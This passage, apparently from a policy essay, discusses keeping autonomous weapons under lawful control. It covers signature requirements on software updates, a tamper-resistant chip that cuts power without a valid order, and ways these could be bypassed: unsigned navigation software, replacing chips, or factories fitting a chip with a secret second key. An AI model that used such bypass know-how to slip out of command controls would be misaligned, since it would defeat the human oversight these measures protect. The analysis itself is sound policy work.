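The rules could require five signatures for software updates as well. The keyholders could not sensibly review every change to a navigation system, so the requirement would have to cover only the part that checks signatures. New navigation software could then bypass that check. Engineers could largely prevent this by adding a separate chip that cannot be reprogrammed remotely and that cuts power to the weapon or the motors unless it has received a valid order.

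A president could still have technicians replace the chips, but they would have to open the machines one at a time. For a force of several thousand, that would take many people and weeks of work, and there is a good chance that somebody would refuse or talk to a reporter. Because this bypass would be slow and visible, it would be much less dangerous than an update sent overnight.

There is still little law on software changes. Slotkin's bill would require notice to Congress when a modification made a system's algorithms substantially different, but it covers only systems with a waiver and allows the notice to come up to five days after the change. Suppliers may not be much of an obstacle either. Arms Control Today reported that in early 2026 the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against using its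 models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

The defense bill would permit a single combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. That command could install the same chip everywhere and keep proper records of it, but centralization would also make its commander the person a president most needed to control.

New machines need checking as well, because a factory could leave the chip out or fit one that accepts a second, secret key. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would be the natural inspector, and the Senate committee wants it to test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request for that year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.
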